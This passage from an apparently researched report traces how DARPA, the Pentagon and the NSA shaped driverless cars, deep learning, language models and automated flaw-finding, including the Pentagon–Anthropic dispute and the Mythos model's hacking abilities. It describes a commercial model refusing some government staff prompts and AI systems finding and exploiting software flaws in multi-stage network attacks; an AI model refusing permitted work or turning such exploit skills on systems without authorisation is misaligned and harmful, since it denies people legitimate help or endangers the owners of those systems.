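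The best vehicle of 2004 covered 5% of the course before it got stuck on an embankment. Nineteen months later, 22 of the 23 finalists went further. This progress suggests that the main components were ready by then and that teams mostly needed time and a reason to combine them. Computers were far faster than in the 1980s. Satellite navigation, which the US military had built for itself, gave the vehicles their position. DARPA also gave the teams a list of closely spaced points along the route, so the vehicles did not have to choose their own way across country, as the 1983 plan had required.

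Stanford's car also coped better with the changes in light and surface that Martin Marietta's vehicle had been unable to handle. Laser scanners on the roof measured the shape of nearby ground to identify where it was safe to drive. The computer then learned what that safe ground looked like to the camera and searched for similar ground beyond the range of the lasers. It kept updating this description, so programmers didn't have to write rules for wet gravel or evening sun. The car averaged about 31 km/h.

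In 2007 the vehicles had to obey California traffic law, take turns at junctions, park, and share the streets with each other and human drivers. Five of the six finishers used a rotating laser scanner from Velodyne, a loudspeaker company. Its founder had built an entry for the first race and then decided to sell sensors.

### From the races to Waymo

Google started its self-driving car project in January 2009 with people from teams that had entered DARPA's driverless-vehicle races. Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team in 2005, ran the project. Chris Urmson, technical leader of the winning team in 2007, joined him, as did Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a self-balancing motorcycle in the first two races. They brought laser scanning, detailed maps and software that estimates a vehicle's position from uncertain measurements. In 2010 they completed their first assignment, which was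 to drive ten Californian routes of about 160 km each without human intervention. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. Dmitri Dolgov, who had worked on Stanford's 2007 car, became its co-chief executive in 2021.

*ARPA and SCI* suggests that Waymo would not exist without the Grand Challenges. That may be right, since nearly all the company's early leaders had taken part. The same claim about driverless cars in general is less convincing, because carmakers in Germany and Japan had worked on them for years and the potential market was enormous. The races probably brought the first driverless taxis forward by several years. DARPA awarded $5.5 million in prizes across all three, including second and third prizes in 2007, and gave some teams development contracts, while Google and later investors spent billions of dollars turning the technology into a service.

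Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, 37 years after Strategic Computing began and 16 years after the first race. In February 2026 the company was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. In China, Baidu's service had reached 250,000 driverless rides a week by late 2025. Remote staff can advise Waymo's cars in confusing situations, but the cars drive themselves.

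Military ground vehicles are far behind. In 2009 the Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems, which was to supply many of the Army's robots, and the US military came nowhere near the one-third goal in 2015. The Army halted its Robotic Combat Vehicle programme in 2025. The Marine Corps has a missile launcher on a cabless truck, which people steer remotely or set to follow another vehicle. Israel began patrolling the Gaza border with a few Guardium vehicles around 2008, but these followed planned routes under an operator's supervision. Ukraine and Russia use many ground robots to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, but operators still steer most of them remotely.

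Military demand therefore did not produce driverless vehicles on schedule, either in the 1980s or by 2015. It most clearly sped up development when DARPA offered prizes for a task that was nearly feasible. Taxi companies also had an easier problem, because they can map every street in advance, choose cities with good weather and stop the car if something goes wrong. An army's vehicles have to cross unmapped ground while an enemy jams their satellite navigation, and stopping there exposes them to attack.

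## Deep learning and language models: commercial demand takes the lead

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers of adjustable weights. During the 2010s it replaced older methods in speech recognition, translation and face recognition, and it made today's language models possible. DARPA started a neural network programme in 1988, separate from Strategic Computing, and one on deep learning about twenty years later. Funding records support a more modest claim about these programmes than that they caused the advance. If they had caused it, security agencies would have influenced nearly every AI capability that followed.

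### DARPA's neural network programmes

In the mid-1980s researchers found practical ways to train networks with more than one layer of weights. In 1987 DARPA paid for a study of the field through MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, according to Alspector and Dietterich. The programme that followed tried neural networks on sonar signals, automatic target recognition and speech. DARPA also supported special chips, including two from Intel, but rapidly improving ordinary processors soon overtook them. Funding for neural networks later declined.

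DARPA's Deep Learning programme began in 2009 according to Alspector and Dietterich, and in 2010 according to DARPA's *Deep Learning* (2020). The agency probably asked for proposals in one year and signed contracts in the next. It wanted software that could spot objects and activities in surveillance images, make sense of text, and learn mostly from unlabelled data. Wired (2010) reported that Yann LeCun and Rob Fergus of New York University had $2 million and four years for their part. Other teams worked at Stanford, Berkeley, Pennsylvania State University and the University of Montreal. DARPA credits the programme with many of the techniques behind the current rise of AI.

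Neither history is independent of DARPA. The agency published one of them, and Alspector and Dietterich thank it for supporting the other, which a DARPA programme manager helped to organise.

The dates also weaken DARPA's claim, as they did for its link analysis programme. LeCun had developed his best-known networks at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, and banks were using them to read cheques in the 1990s. In October 2008 NYU announced that LeCun's laboratory, Andrew Ng of Stanford and three other researchers had won a National Science Foundation grant for "Deep Learning in the Mammalian Visual Cortex". In 2009 the machine learning conference ICML held a workshop on such networks in Montreal, and three of the workshop's five organisers came from Canadian universities.

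Canada had supported the field when it was unfashionable. Geoffrey Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he did not want to depend on American military funding. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which receives much of its money from governments, started a programme on neural computation led by Hinton. LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal took part. In 2006 Hinton's group revived interest in deep networks by publishing a method for training them one layer at a time.

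DARPA's money still mattered because the field was so small. The agency had paid for LeCun's work on off-road robots from 2004, and $2 million was a substantial sum for two professors. Canadian researchers also benefited from older DARPA programmes. In 2009 Hinton's students showed what deep networks could do in speech recognition using TIMIT, a collection of recordings that DARPA had funded in the 1980s. So the agency probably sped up deep learning a little, after other sponsors had started it.

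### ImageNet and graphics chips

Most researchers outside the field took notice in 2012, when Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won a contest to recognise objects in photographs. The contest used ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li had begun at Princeton University. Her team gathered pictures from the web and paid people through Amazon's online labour market to label them. The 2009 paper that introduced ImageNet lists funding from the National Science Foundation, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo, and none from a security agency.

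Contestants trained their programs on 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. A program made an error if the right category was not among its five guesses for a test picture. The Toronto network had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It learned entirely from labelled pictures, whereas DARPA had backed learning from unlabelled ones. DARPA's list of universities in its programme also does not include Toronto, though the list may be incomplete.

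The ImageNet contest followed the common task method that DARPA had promoted. But by 2010 academics could run such a contest without a military sponsor, and Fei-Fei Li's team modelled theirs on a European one, PASCAL VOC.

Krizhevsky trained the network in under a week on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games. Drawing a game scene means doing the same simple arithmetic for millions of points at once, and a neural network needs similar calculations. Sales to gamers paid for the chips, though DARPA had a small part here too. Ian Buck, who led development of Nvidia's software for general computing on graphics chips, had earlier created a programming language for them at Stanford, partly with DARPA funding.

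Internet companies then took over most of the funding. In 2013 Google bought Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever's three-person company for a reported $44 million. That was 22 times what DARPA had given LeCun and Fergus for four years' work. Facebook hired LeCun the same year.

### What language models inherited

Current language models do the same job as those inside speech recognisers and statistical translators, which is to estimate how probable a text is. They predict each word from the words before it:

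P(text) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories had studied the prediction of English text by 1951, and IBM's speech group turned such prediction into a practical tool in the 1970s. IBM's models usually predicted each word from only the one or two words before it. Current models can use hundreds of thousands of preceding words, and they write by repeatedly choosing a probable next word or part of a word.

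IBM's speech researchers also introduced a standard score for such predictions, called perplexity. Suppose a model gives the four words of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2. Their product is 0.0025, and

perplexity = (1 / 0.0025)^(1/4) ≈ 4.5

The model's uncertainty was therefore about the same as in a choice among four or five equally likely words. OpenAI reported perplexity for its early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. One of the tests it used was the Penn Treebank, a collection of text that the University of Pennsylvania assembled partly with DARPA money.

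The transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, came from translation research. Early neural translators compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, so they lost details of long sentences. In 2014 Bengio's group in Montreal, with Canadian public funding, introduced attention, which lets the program look back at the source and calculate how much weight to give each word. In 2017 researchers at Google built the transformer, which relies on attention throughout and can process all the words of a training sentence at once.

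Take the sentence "The bridge survived the storm because it was strong." A German translator has to know what "it" refers to, because the German word for "bridge" is feminine and the word for "storm" is masculine. The network gives every word a score for its relevance to "it". Suppose the scores are 2 for "bridge", 1 for "storm" and 0 for "strong", and ignore the other words. The network converts these scores into weights with the formula

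weight = e^score / (sum of e^score over all the words)

The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then averages the vectors for the three words in those proportions and uses the result to update its vector for "it", which now depends mostly on "bridge". The network learns to score words from its training examples, without a programmer writing a rule about pronouns.

Google tested the transformer on English–German and English–French translation. In 2018 OpenAI trained a model that used part of the same design to predict the next word in thousands of unpublished books, and found that it could then learn other language tasks with little further training. Larger models trained on web text could do many tasks with no further training.

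Language models draw heavily on fields that security agencies had supported for decades. The agencies paid for test sets and for the education of many researchers. DARPA also helped fund IBM's work on BLEU, the translation score that Google used to evaluate the transformer.

This debt does not prove that the agencies caused language models to appear when they did. Next-word prediction began in company laboratories, and the attention mechanism came from a university in Canada. The text for Google's translation tests came largely from European institutions and the web, and the language pairs had large commercial markets, unlike the Arabic that DARPA had promoted. Without any of DARPA's collections, Google's researchers would still have had enough data to train a transformer. They might have had fewer experienced colleagues, and nobody can say how much that would have delayed them.

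The case that security agencies steered the development of language models is even weaker. DARPA had asked for separate translators, transcribers and office assistants, each with its own targets, rather than one system that could learn all those tasks from ordinary text. The models' ability to do many tasks surprised even the companies that built them.

### Public and private spending

In September 2018 DARPA announced AI Next, a plan to spend $2 billion over five years. That was large by the agency's standards, but Martinez, Malyska and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cite an estimate that big technology companies were spending about $30 billion a year on AI research and development, roughly 75 times the plan's annual average. The researchers, who worked at Lincoln Laboratory with Air Force funding, concluded that the Pentagon should use commercial technology where it could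 and choose its own investments carefully.

| Spending | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's AI Next plan | 2018, average per year | $0.4 billion |
| Pentagon budget request for AI | Fiscal 2025 | $1.8 billion |
| Pentagon budget request for autonomous systems | Fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | 2025 | About $400 billion |
| The same four companies' plans as of February | 2026 | About $650 billion |

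The rows measure different things. Most of the $13.4 billion was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Some of the companies' data centres serve advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud computing, and the intelligence agencies keep much of their spending secret. But none of these problems is big enough to close the gap.

In the simple model of arrival times, T = D / (g + p), suppose that companies spending $400 billion a year would reach some general capability in ten years. If the Pentagon put its entire $1.8 billion a year into the same work, the capability would arrive about 16 days earlier. An agency could therefore do little to speed up general-purpose models by spending more, though it could still make a large difference to a narrow task that companies neglect, such as recognising vehicles in infrared video.

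### How the Pentagon buys language models

American agencies now mostly adapt models that companies have built for other customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history of one supplier, Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies began using its model Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In 2025 the commercial model refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which suggests why government customers might want their own version.

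In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI won agreements with the same ceiling that summer.

The Pentagon opened a portal called GenAI.mil in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. At first it offered only Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that Grok and ChatGPT were added on 31 August 2026. All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. The military version of ChatGPT is meant for planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling in travel forms. Office workers elsewhere use ChatGPT for similar tasks, so the Pentagon is clearly following commercial demand here.

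The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memo of 5 June, made this practice general policy. It directed agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and to develop their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. It also gave them 120 days to speed up purchases from several suppliers, with the aim of "closing the capability gap" between the public and national security staff. The White House therefore assumed that the public had better models than those staff did, whereas in 1971 DARPA was paying for speech recognisers that nobody could buy.

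The memo leaves agencies some room to steer AI development. It requires them to prioritise research that makes AI more reliable and easier to control, plan secure computing centres and a range for testing AI, and help developers protect their models from theft. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees signs of greater caution in the memo and in an executive order from the same week that gave the NSA a role in testing models' hacking abilities. But the memo's deadlines for buying and using AI suggest at least as much emphasis on speed.

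Two of its provisions limit suppliers' power. The first bars any company from having the ability to disable, degrade or secretly change a model that the armed forces depend on. The second requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. The Pentagon was already in court over much the same issue.

### The dispute with Anthropic

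In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing how to add Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He warned that the Pentagon would otherwise label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March.

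The Pentagon argues that commanders and elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. It has said it does not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or use weapons without human involvement, but it objects to needing a company's permission. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if officials called it in real time. He also warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war.

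Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a version of this argument that does not depend on sabotage. Thayer argues that a company is free to turn down military work, but that one that accepts it and keeps control over lawful uses leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on. Thayer's organisation, the America First Policy Institute, supported the government in court.

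Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. The company also argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit on surveillance, because AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and cannot change or shut down a model after delivery.

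Two courts reached opposite conclusions under different laws. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but found little sign that officials really feared sabotage. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

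On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* describes a broader worry that the same judges raised at the hearing in May, where Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Her concern applies to any language model, and the government had conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than other models in this respect. The majority's stronger point is that judges are badly placed to overrule the Pentagon on how much risk to accept from a supplier it does not trust.

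Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

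### How far a buyer can shape a general-purpose model

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It was not asking for a new ability. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically. The dispute is therefore weak evidence about whether a security agency can decide what a model learns to do, but better evidence about the agency's bargaining power.

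The contract gave the Pentagon little power over Anthropic. It was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of the company's revenue, which was running at about $14 billion a year in February 2026. Hegseth's order to contractors was a much bigger threat because it affected Anthropic's other customers. The company has estimated its lost business in the billions of dollars. A government can therefore put much more pressure on a developer than the size of its purchases suggests, but in this case the Pentagon used that pressure to change the terms of use.

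The Pentagon could do without Claude because it had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Yet officials kept discussing Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, and news reports in April indicated that the NSA had begun using it. The government was trying to exclude Anthropic and use its latest model at the same time, which suggests that the best commercial models are hard for agencies to replace.

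Claude Gov shows that a security customer can more easily get a developer to loosen a model's restrictions than to change its basic abilities. Companies can relax a usage policy, or train a model to refuse fewer requests, after they have paid for the most expensive part of its development. Changing the model's basic abilities may require different data and another long training run, which a developer has little reason to undertake for a customer that provides a small share of its income. The government might be able to demand such work under the Defense Production Act, but no court has decided whether it could use the act to force a company to train a different model.

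## Finding software flaws: from military contests to commercial models

A security flaw is a mistake in software that lets an outsider make a program do something its developers did not intend, such as reveal a password. A machine that finds flaws quickly helps both the people who maintain the software and anyone who wants to break in. Finding flaws is therefore a dangerous capability, meaning one that could cause large-scale harm if misused or uncontrolled. DARPA set out to automate the work in 2014, before language models could help. By 2026, commercial models built for general use were finding far more flaws than any system from DARPA's contests.

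### Finding, proving and patching

To find a flaw, a person or a program looks for an input that makes the software misbehave, such as a damaged picture file that crashes a photo viewer. An input that reliably triggers the flaw proves that it is real. Patching the flaw means changing the code so that the flaw disappears and everything else still works. Only defenders have to do this, not attackers, and they then have to get users to install the new version.

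Before language models, researchers relied mainly on fuzzing and symbolic execution to find software flaws. Fuzzing, or random input testing, runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and uses feedback from each run to choose the next ones. Symbolic execution works out mathematically which inputs would send the program down a particular path, as ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* explains.

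Suppose a program crashes only if a four-byte number in a file has one particular value. There are about 4.3 billion (2³²) possible values, so a fuzzer making 10,000 random guesses a second would take about five days on average. If two such numbers had to be right at once, it would take about 58 million years. A symbolic executor can often solve for both numbers directly, because the program's code contains the conditions they must meet. But each independent yes-or-no check doubles the number of routes through a program, so 30 checks allow about a billion. David Brumley, a Carnegie Mellon professor, wrote on his team's blog that fuzzing was good at finding shallow bugs quickly, while symbolic execution reached deeper but was "not always fast enough", according to Defense One (2016).

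### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge asked teams to build machines that could attack and defend software without human help. DARPA registered 104 teams in 2014, and 28 of them reached the qualifying round in June 2015. Most of the early entrants funded themselves, while a smaller invited group received seed money. The qualifying task, described in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, was to find and fix flaws in 131 purpose-built programs within 24 hours. The best seven teams went on to the final in Las Vegas in August 2016.

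The final lasted more than eight hours and ran for more than 95 rounds. Each machine received programs without their source code. It earned points for exploits that worked against its rivals' copies and for patches that were secure, kept every feature working and did not slow the program much. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, says that if a patch slowed a program by more than 5%, leaving the flaw in place could be better. DARPA also gave each team's patches to its rivals, who could copy them or look for a way round them.

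Mayhem, built by Brumley's company ForAllSecure, won first place and $2 million. Xandra, from TECHx, won $1 million for second place, and Mechanical Phish, from the Santa Barbara team Shellphish, won $750,000 for third, according to DARPA (2016). Mayhem found 67% of its bugs by fuzzing and 33% by symbolic execution. These figures understate the role of symbolic execution, because it was often used to reach a promising part of a program before the fuzzer took over.

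Mayhem then played against 14 human teams in the annual hacking tournament at the DEF CON conference. It came last, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555, but was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days. DARPA's programme manager had predicted that any finish other than last would be shocking.

Brumley writes that Carnegie Mellon and groups at Berkeley and Santa Barbara had worked on the problem for over a decade before DARPA's contest. In one study, Mayhem checked 37,391 programs from the free operating system Debian and found 13,875 new bugs, at 28 cents each. Only 250 of its exploits would have given an intruder control of a command line. By Brumley's account, researchers had been looking for the best single technique, and the contest taught them to combine several. He won the contest and had a company to promote, but Shellphish had also combined fuzzing with symbolic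 execution, which gives his account some support.

Commercial use came slowly. ForAllSecure launched its first commercial product in 2019, according to Bugcrowd, which later bought the company. That was five years after the programme began, and the product never came into wide use. The Stack reports that the company raised $36 million from investors and had an early Defense Department contract worth $45 million, so its largest known customer was still the military. *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne* (Goodman and Dinaburg, 2018) describes how Trail of Bits, a security firm that had entered the contest, adapted its system for paid code audits.

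### The AI Cyber Challenge

In 2023 DARPA announced a second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, together with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health research. This time the targets were real open-source programs, including the Linux kernel at the core of many operating systems. Organisers planted flaws in copies of the code. The competing systems had to find the flaws, prove they existed and write patches, and could use commercial language models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 worth of access to their models for the final.

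DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million, including $2 million for each of the seven finalists. At the final in August 2025, Team Atlanta won a further $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. To collect the money, teams had to release their systems as open-source software.

| | Semi-final, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
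| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The results for the final come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it to 63. It describes the 68% as a share of the flaws teams identified, but 43 is 68% of the 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 that teams found.

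The share of flaws found rose from 37% in the semi-final to 86% in the final a year later. Better language models were probably part of the reason, but the contest had also changed. The finalists had a year to improve their systems, three unscored practice rounds and much looser limits on computing. The organisers dropped a semi-final rule that let a team submit a patch only for a flaw it had found itself. The two rounds also used different flaws, so the rise does not measure how much the models had improved.

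DARPA's cost figure of $152 per competition task also needs careful reading. *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" could be a proof, a patch, an assessment of a bug report or a bundle of these. The teams spent $359,000 in the final, including $82,000 on language models. That is about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws they found, although seven teams were searching the same code and often found the same flaws.

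Sources also differ on the number of real flaws. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports 25 in ten projects, 12 of which the teams patched. *Hack to the Future* (Woeste) reports that independent engineers reproduced 27 issues, but that some were not security problems. For example, one project tells users to expect errors when it processes documents, so an input that only causes an error does not count as a flaw there.

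### What language models added to the contest

Zhang and colleagues reexamined the finalists' code and the contest's records. Several of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, so they are not neutral, but their results make the contest look easier than DARPA's summary does. An ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted flaws in at least one of three runs under laboratory conditions. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, which often need more elaborate inputs.

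The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. Language models were probably the main reason, since they could read the code, work out the required input format and write inputs that passed all the checks. One team used only ordinary fuzzing and language models, and found several flaws that fuzzing alone had missed.

The final ranking depended largely on reliability. The second- and third-place systems both stopped working partway through the 143 hours. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied only basic techniques, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three.

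They also gave the planted flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose programming tool, with a model from February 2025. The tool had no special preparation for security work, but it received an input that triggered each flaw, while the contest systems had to find such inputs themselves. Over three runs, it correctly patched 33 of the 63 flaws for about $120 in total. An agent that Zhang and colleagues had designed for patching used the same model and correctly patched 31, for about $222. Automatic tests passed many bad patches from both. Human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that passed, some because they stopped the crash without repairing its cause.

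### Mythos and Project Glasswing

AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, has measured models' hacking skills since 2023. In early 2024 the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks when the institute directed it to.

Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say that the company was concerned about the model's ability to find complex flaws, but worried most about its ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give selected organisations early access, so that they could repair their own software first. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic set aside $100 million worth of free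 use for these organisations.

In about six weeks, Anthropic and roughly 50 partners found more than ten thousand flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then extended access to about 150 more organisations, as it announced in June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Repairs did not keep up with discoveries. Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's public ledger, which on 22 May listed 1,596 flaws that the company had reported to 281 open-source projects. Maintainers had patched 97 of them, or about 6%. The figure was low partly because some of the reports were probably only days old. It is also hard to compare with DARPA's final, where systems patched 80% of the flaws discovered. A contest patch only has to satisfy the organisers, but maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to decide whether a report is right, check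 that the repair breaks nothing and release a new version. Anthropic says that progress now depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch what the models find.

The raw counts also include mistakes. VulnCheck, a security company that reviewed the ledger, describes one project in which Mythos reported five findings. Three were false alarms, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a confirmed flaw. This is only one project, but it is a good reason not to assume that all ten thousand findings are real flaws.

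Schneier is harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling the project "a fantastic PR move". He denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do and objects that Anthropic has not released enough detail for anyone to check its claims. Other sceptics note that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). However, AISI independently found Mythos Preview to be a step up from earlier models. If several companies reached this level within months of each other, Anthropic's lead was smaller than its announcement implied, but there is stronger evidence that the capability is real.

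### Where the skill came from

Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview specifically to find flaws. Rathod (2026) quotes the company's description of the skill as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". This is plausible because a programmer who can follow what a large program does with its input, run experiments and learn from the failures already has most of the skills needed to find flaws.

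The company's claim is not enough on its own, since outsiders cannot inspect the training data, but the experiment with Claude Code supports it. Claude Code, a general programming tool, patched about as many flaws as a specialised agent that used the same model, so special preparation for security added little, at least to patching. The experiment did not test whether Claude Code could find flaws.

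Training aimed at security may still have contributed. Public code and text cover many past flaws and their fixes, so any model trained on them learns something about security even if its developer doesn't intend it. OpenAI and Google may also have trained their models differently from Anthropic.

DARPA's contests probably contributed least. The agency published the code that the 2016 machines had produced, and the 2025 finalists released their systems, so some of this material may have ended up in training data, though it would have been a tiny part of the total. In the second contest, the teams mostly relied on a skill that AI companies had already developed. Two of the seven finalists adapted open-source language models for the task, but only one used its version in the final, because prompting the best commercial models was cheaper and more predictable.

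### The NSA as customer and tester

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the NSA had begun using Mythos Preview by April 2026 despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It was one of around 40 organisations with access, but not one of the 12 that Anthropic had named.

That access was disrupted in June, when the government ordered Anthropic to keep two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for every customer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that some NSA analysts lost Mythos 5 too, though others may have kept older versions. The government later lifted the restrictions.

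The same month, Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official later told *The Economist*'s defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the NSA had used the model in an authorised test of the security of internal networks. Warner's account is therefore poor evidence of what Mythos could do against a defended target.

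The NSA got its role as a tester from an executive order of 2 June, according to Budd (2026), a senator's letter to two White House officials. Under the order, the agency's director uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The order forbids a compulsory licensing scheme, but Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objects that the process is only partly voluntary, because a company can refuse to hand over its model but "can’t decline the label" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

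In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that he did not say which companies were taking part or whether any had yet supplied an unreleased system. The testing programme excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Defense One also cites a *New York Times* report that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it could identify weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The NSA therefore helps decide which models are dangerous and also wants to use the abilities that make them so.

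The NSA's influence may go further than the order suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. It names neither the models nor the sources for this. If the report is right, a security agency now has some control over when a dangerous capability reaches customers, although it did not pay to develop that capability. Outsiders will struggle to judge how the agency uses that control. Budd's letter responded to reports that the government's civilian testing centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on new models.

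### Who reached it first

DARPA sought automatic flaw-finding long before language models could do it. In its first contest, in 2016, machines found, proved and patched flaws without human help, but in programs written for the contest. University researchers had already developed the main methods, and fuzzing was useful to any company with software to protect. The contest therefore probably sped up the work, mainly by pushing researchers to combine their methods, and had little effect on the order in which capabilities arrived.

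Commercial models were the first publicly known systems to find serious flaws in important real software at scale. Woeste reports that three of the teams from DARPA's second contest have since used their systems to find a little over 100 flaws in open-source projects. Anthropic had reported about 15 times as many by May 2026, but it also had far more money for the search, so the ratio is weak evidence of which approach is more efficient. The NSA or another intelligence agency may have had better tools in secret, as agencies have had in cryptography, but the NSA's eagerness to use Mythos suggests that any lead was not large by 2026.

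The strongest argument that DARPA influenced which capabilities matured first concerns patching. In the second contest, a patch earned three times as many points as a proof, so teams had good reason to work on patches, which help defenders and are of little use to attackers. Companies had less reason to prioritize patching, and Project Glasswing soon ran into a shortage of patches. But the test of Claude Code showed that general-purpose models were learning to write patches anyway, and much of the delay comes from the people who have to check and release them. DARPA may have brought automatic patching forward by a year or so, but it is much less likely that Mythos would have arrived later without the two contests.

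## What the cases have in common and how strong the evidence is

Automatic patching is typical of the eight cases in that an agency probably made the capability mature sooner, but it is much harder to show that the agency made it mature before another capability. The table compares the cases, but its shares of effort are rough because nobody has added up the public and private spending on any of these tasks.

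| Case | Agencies' need | Main lever | Agencies' share of effort | Civilian lag (years) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Read Russian, later Arabic and Chinese | Grants, then shared data and tests | 94% of the largest US project to 1963; later share unknown | 5 (2001–2006) | Failure for Russian, steering for Arabic, acceleration for Chinese |
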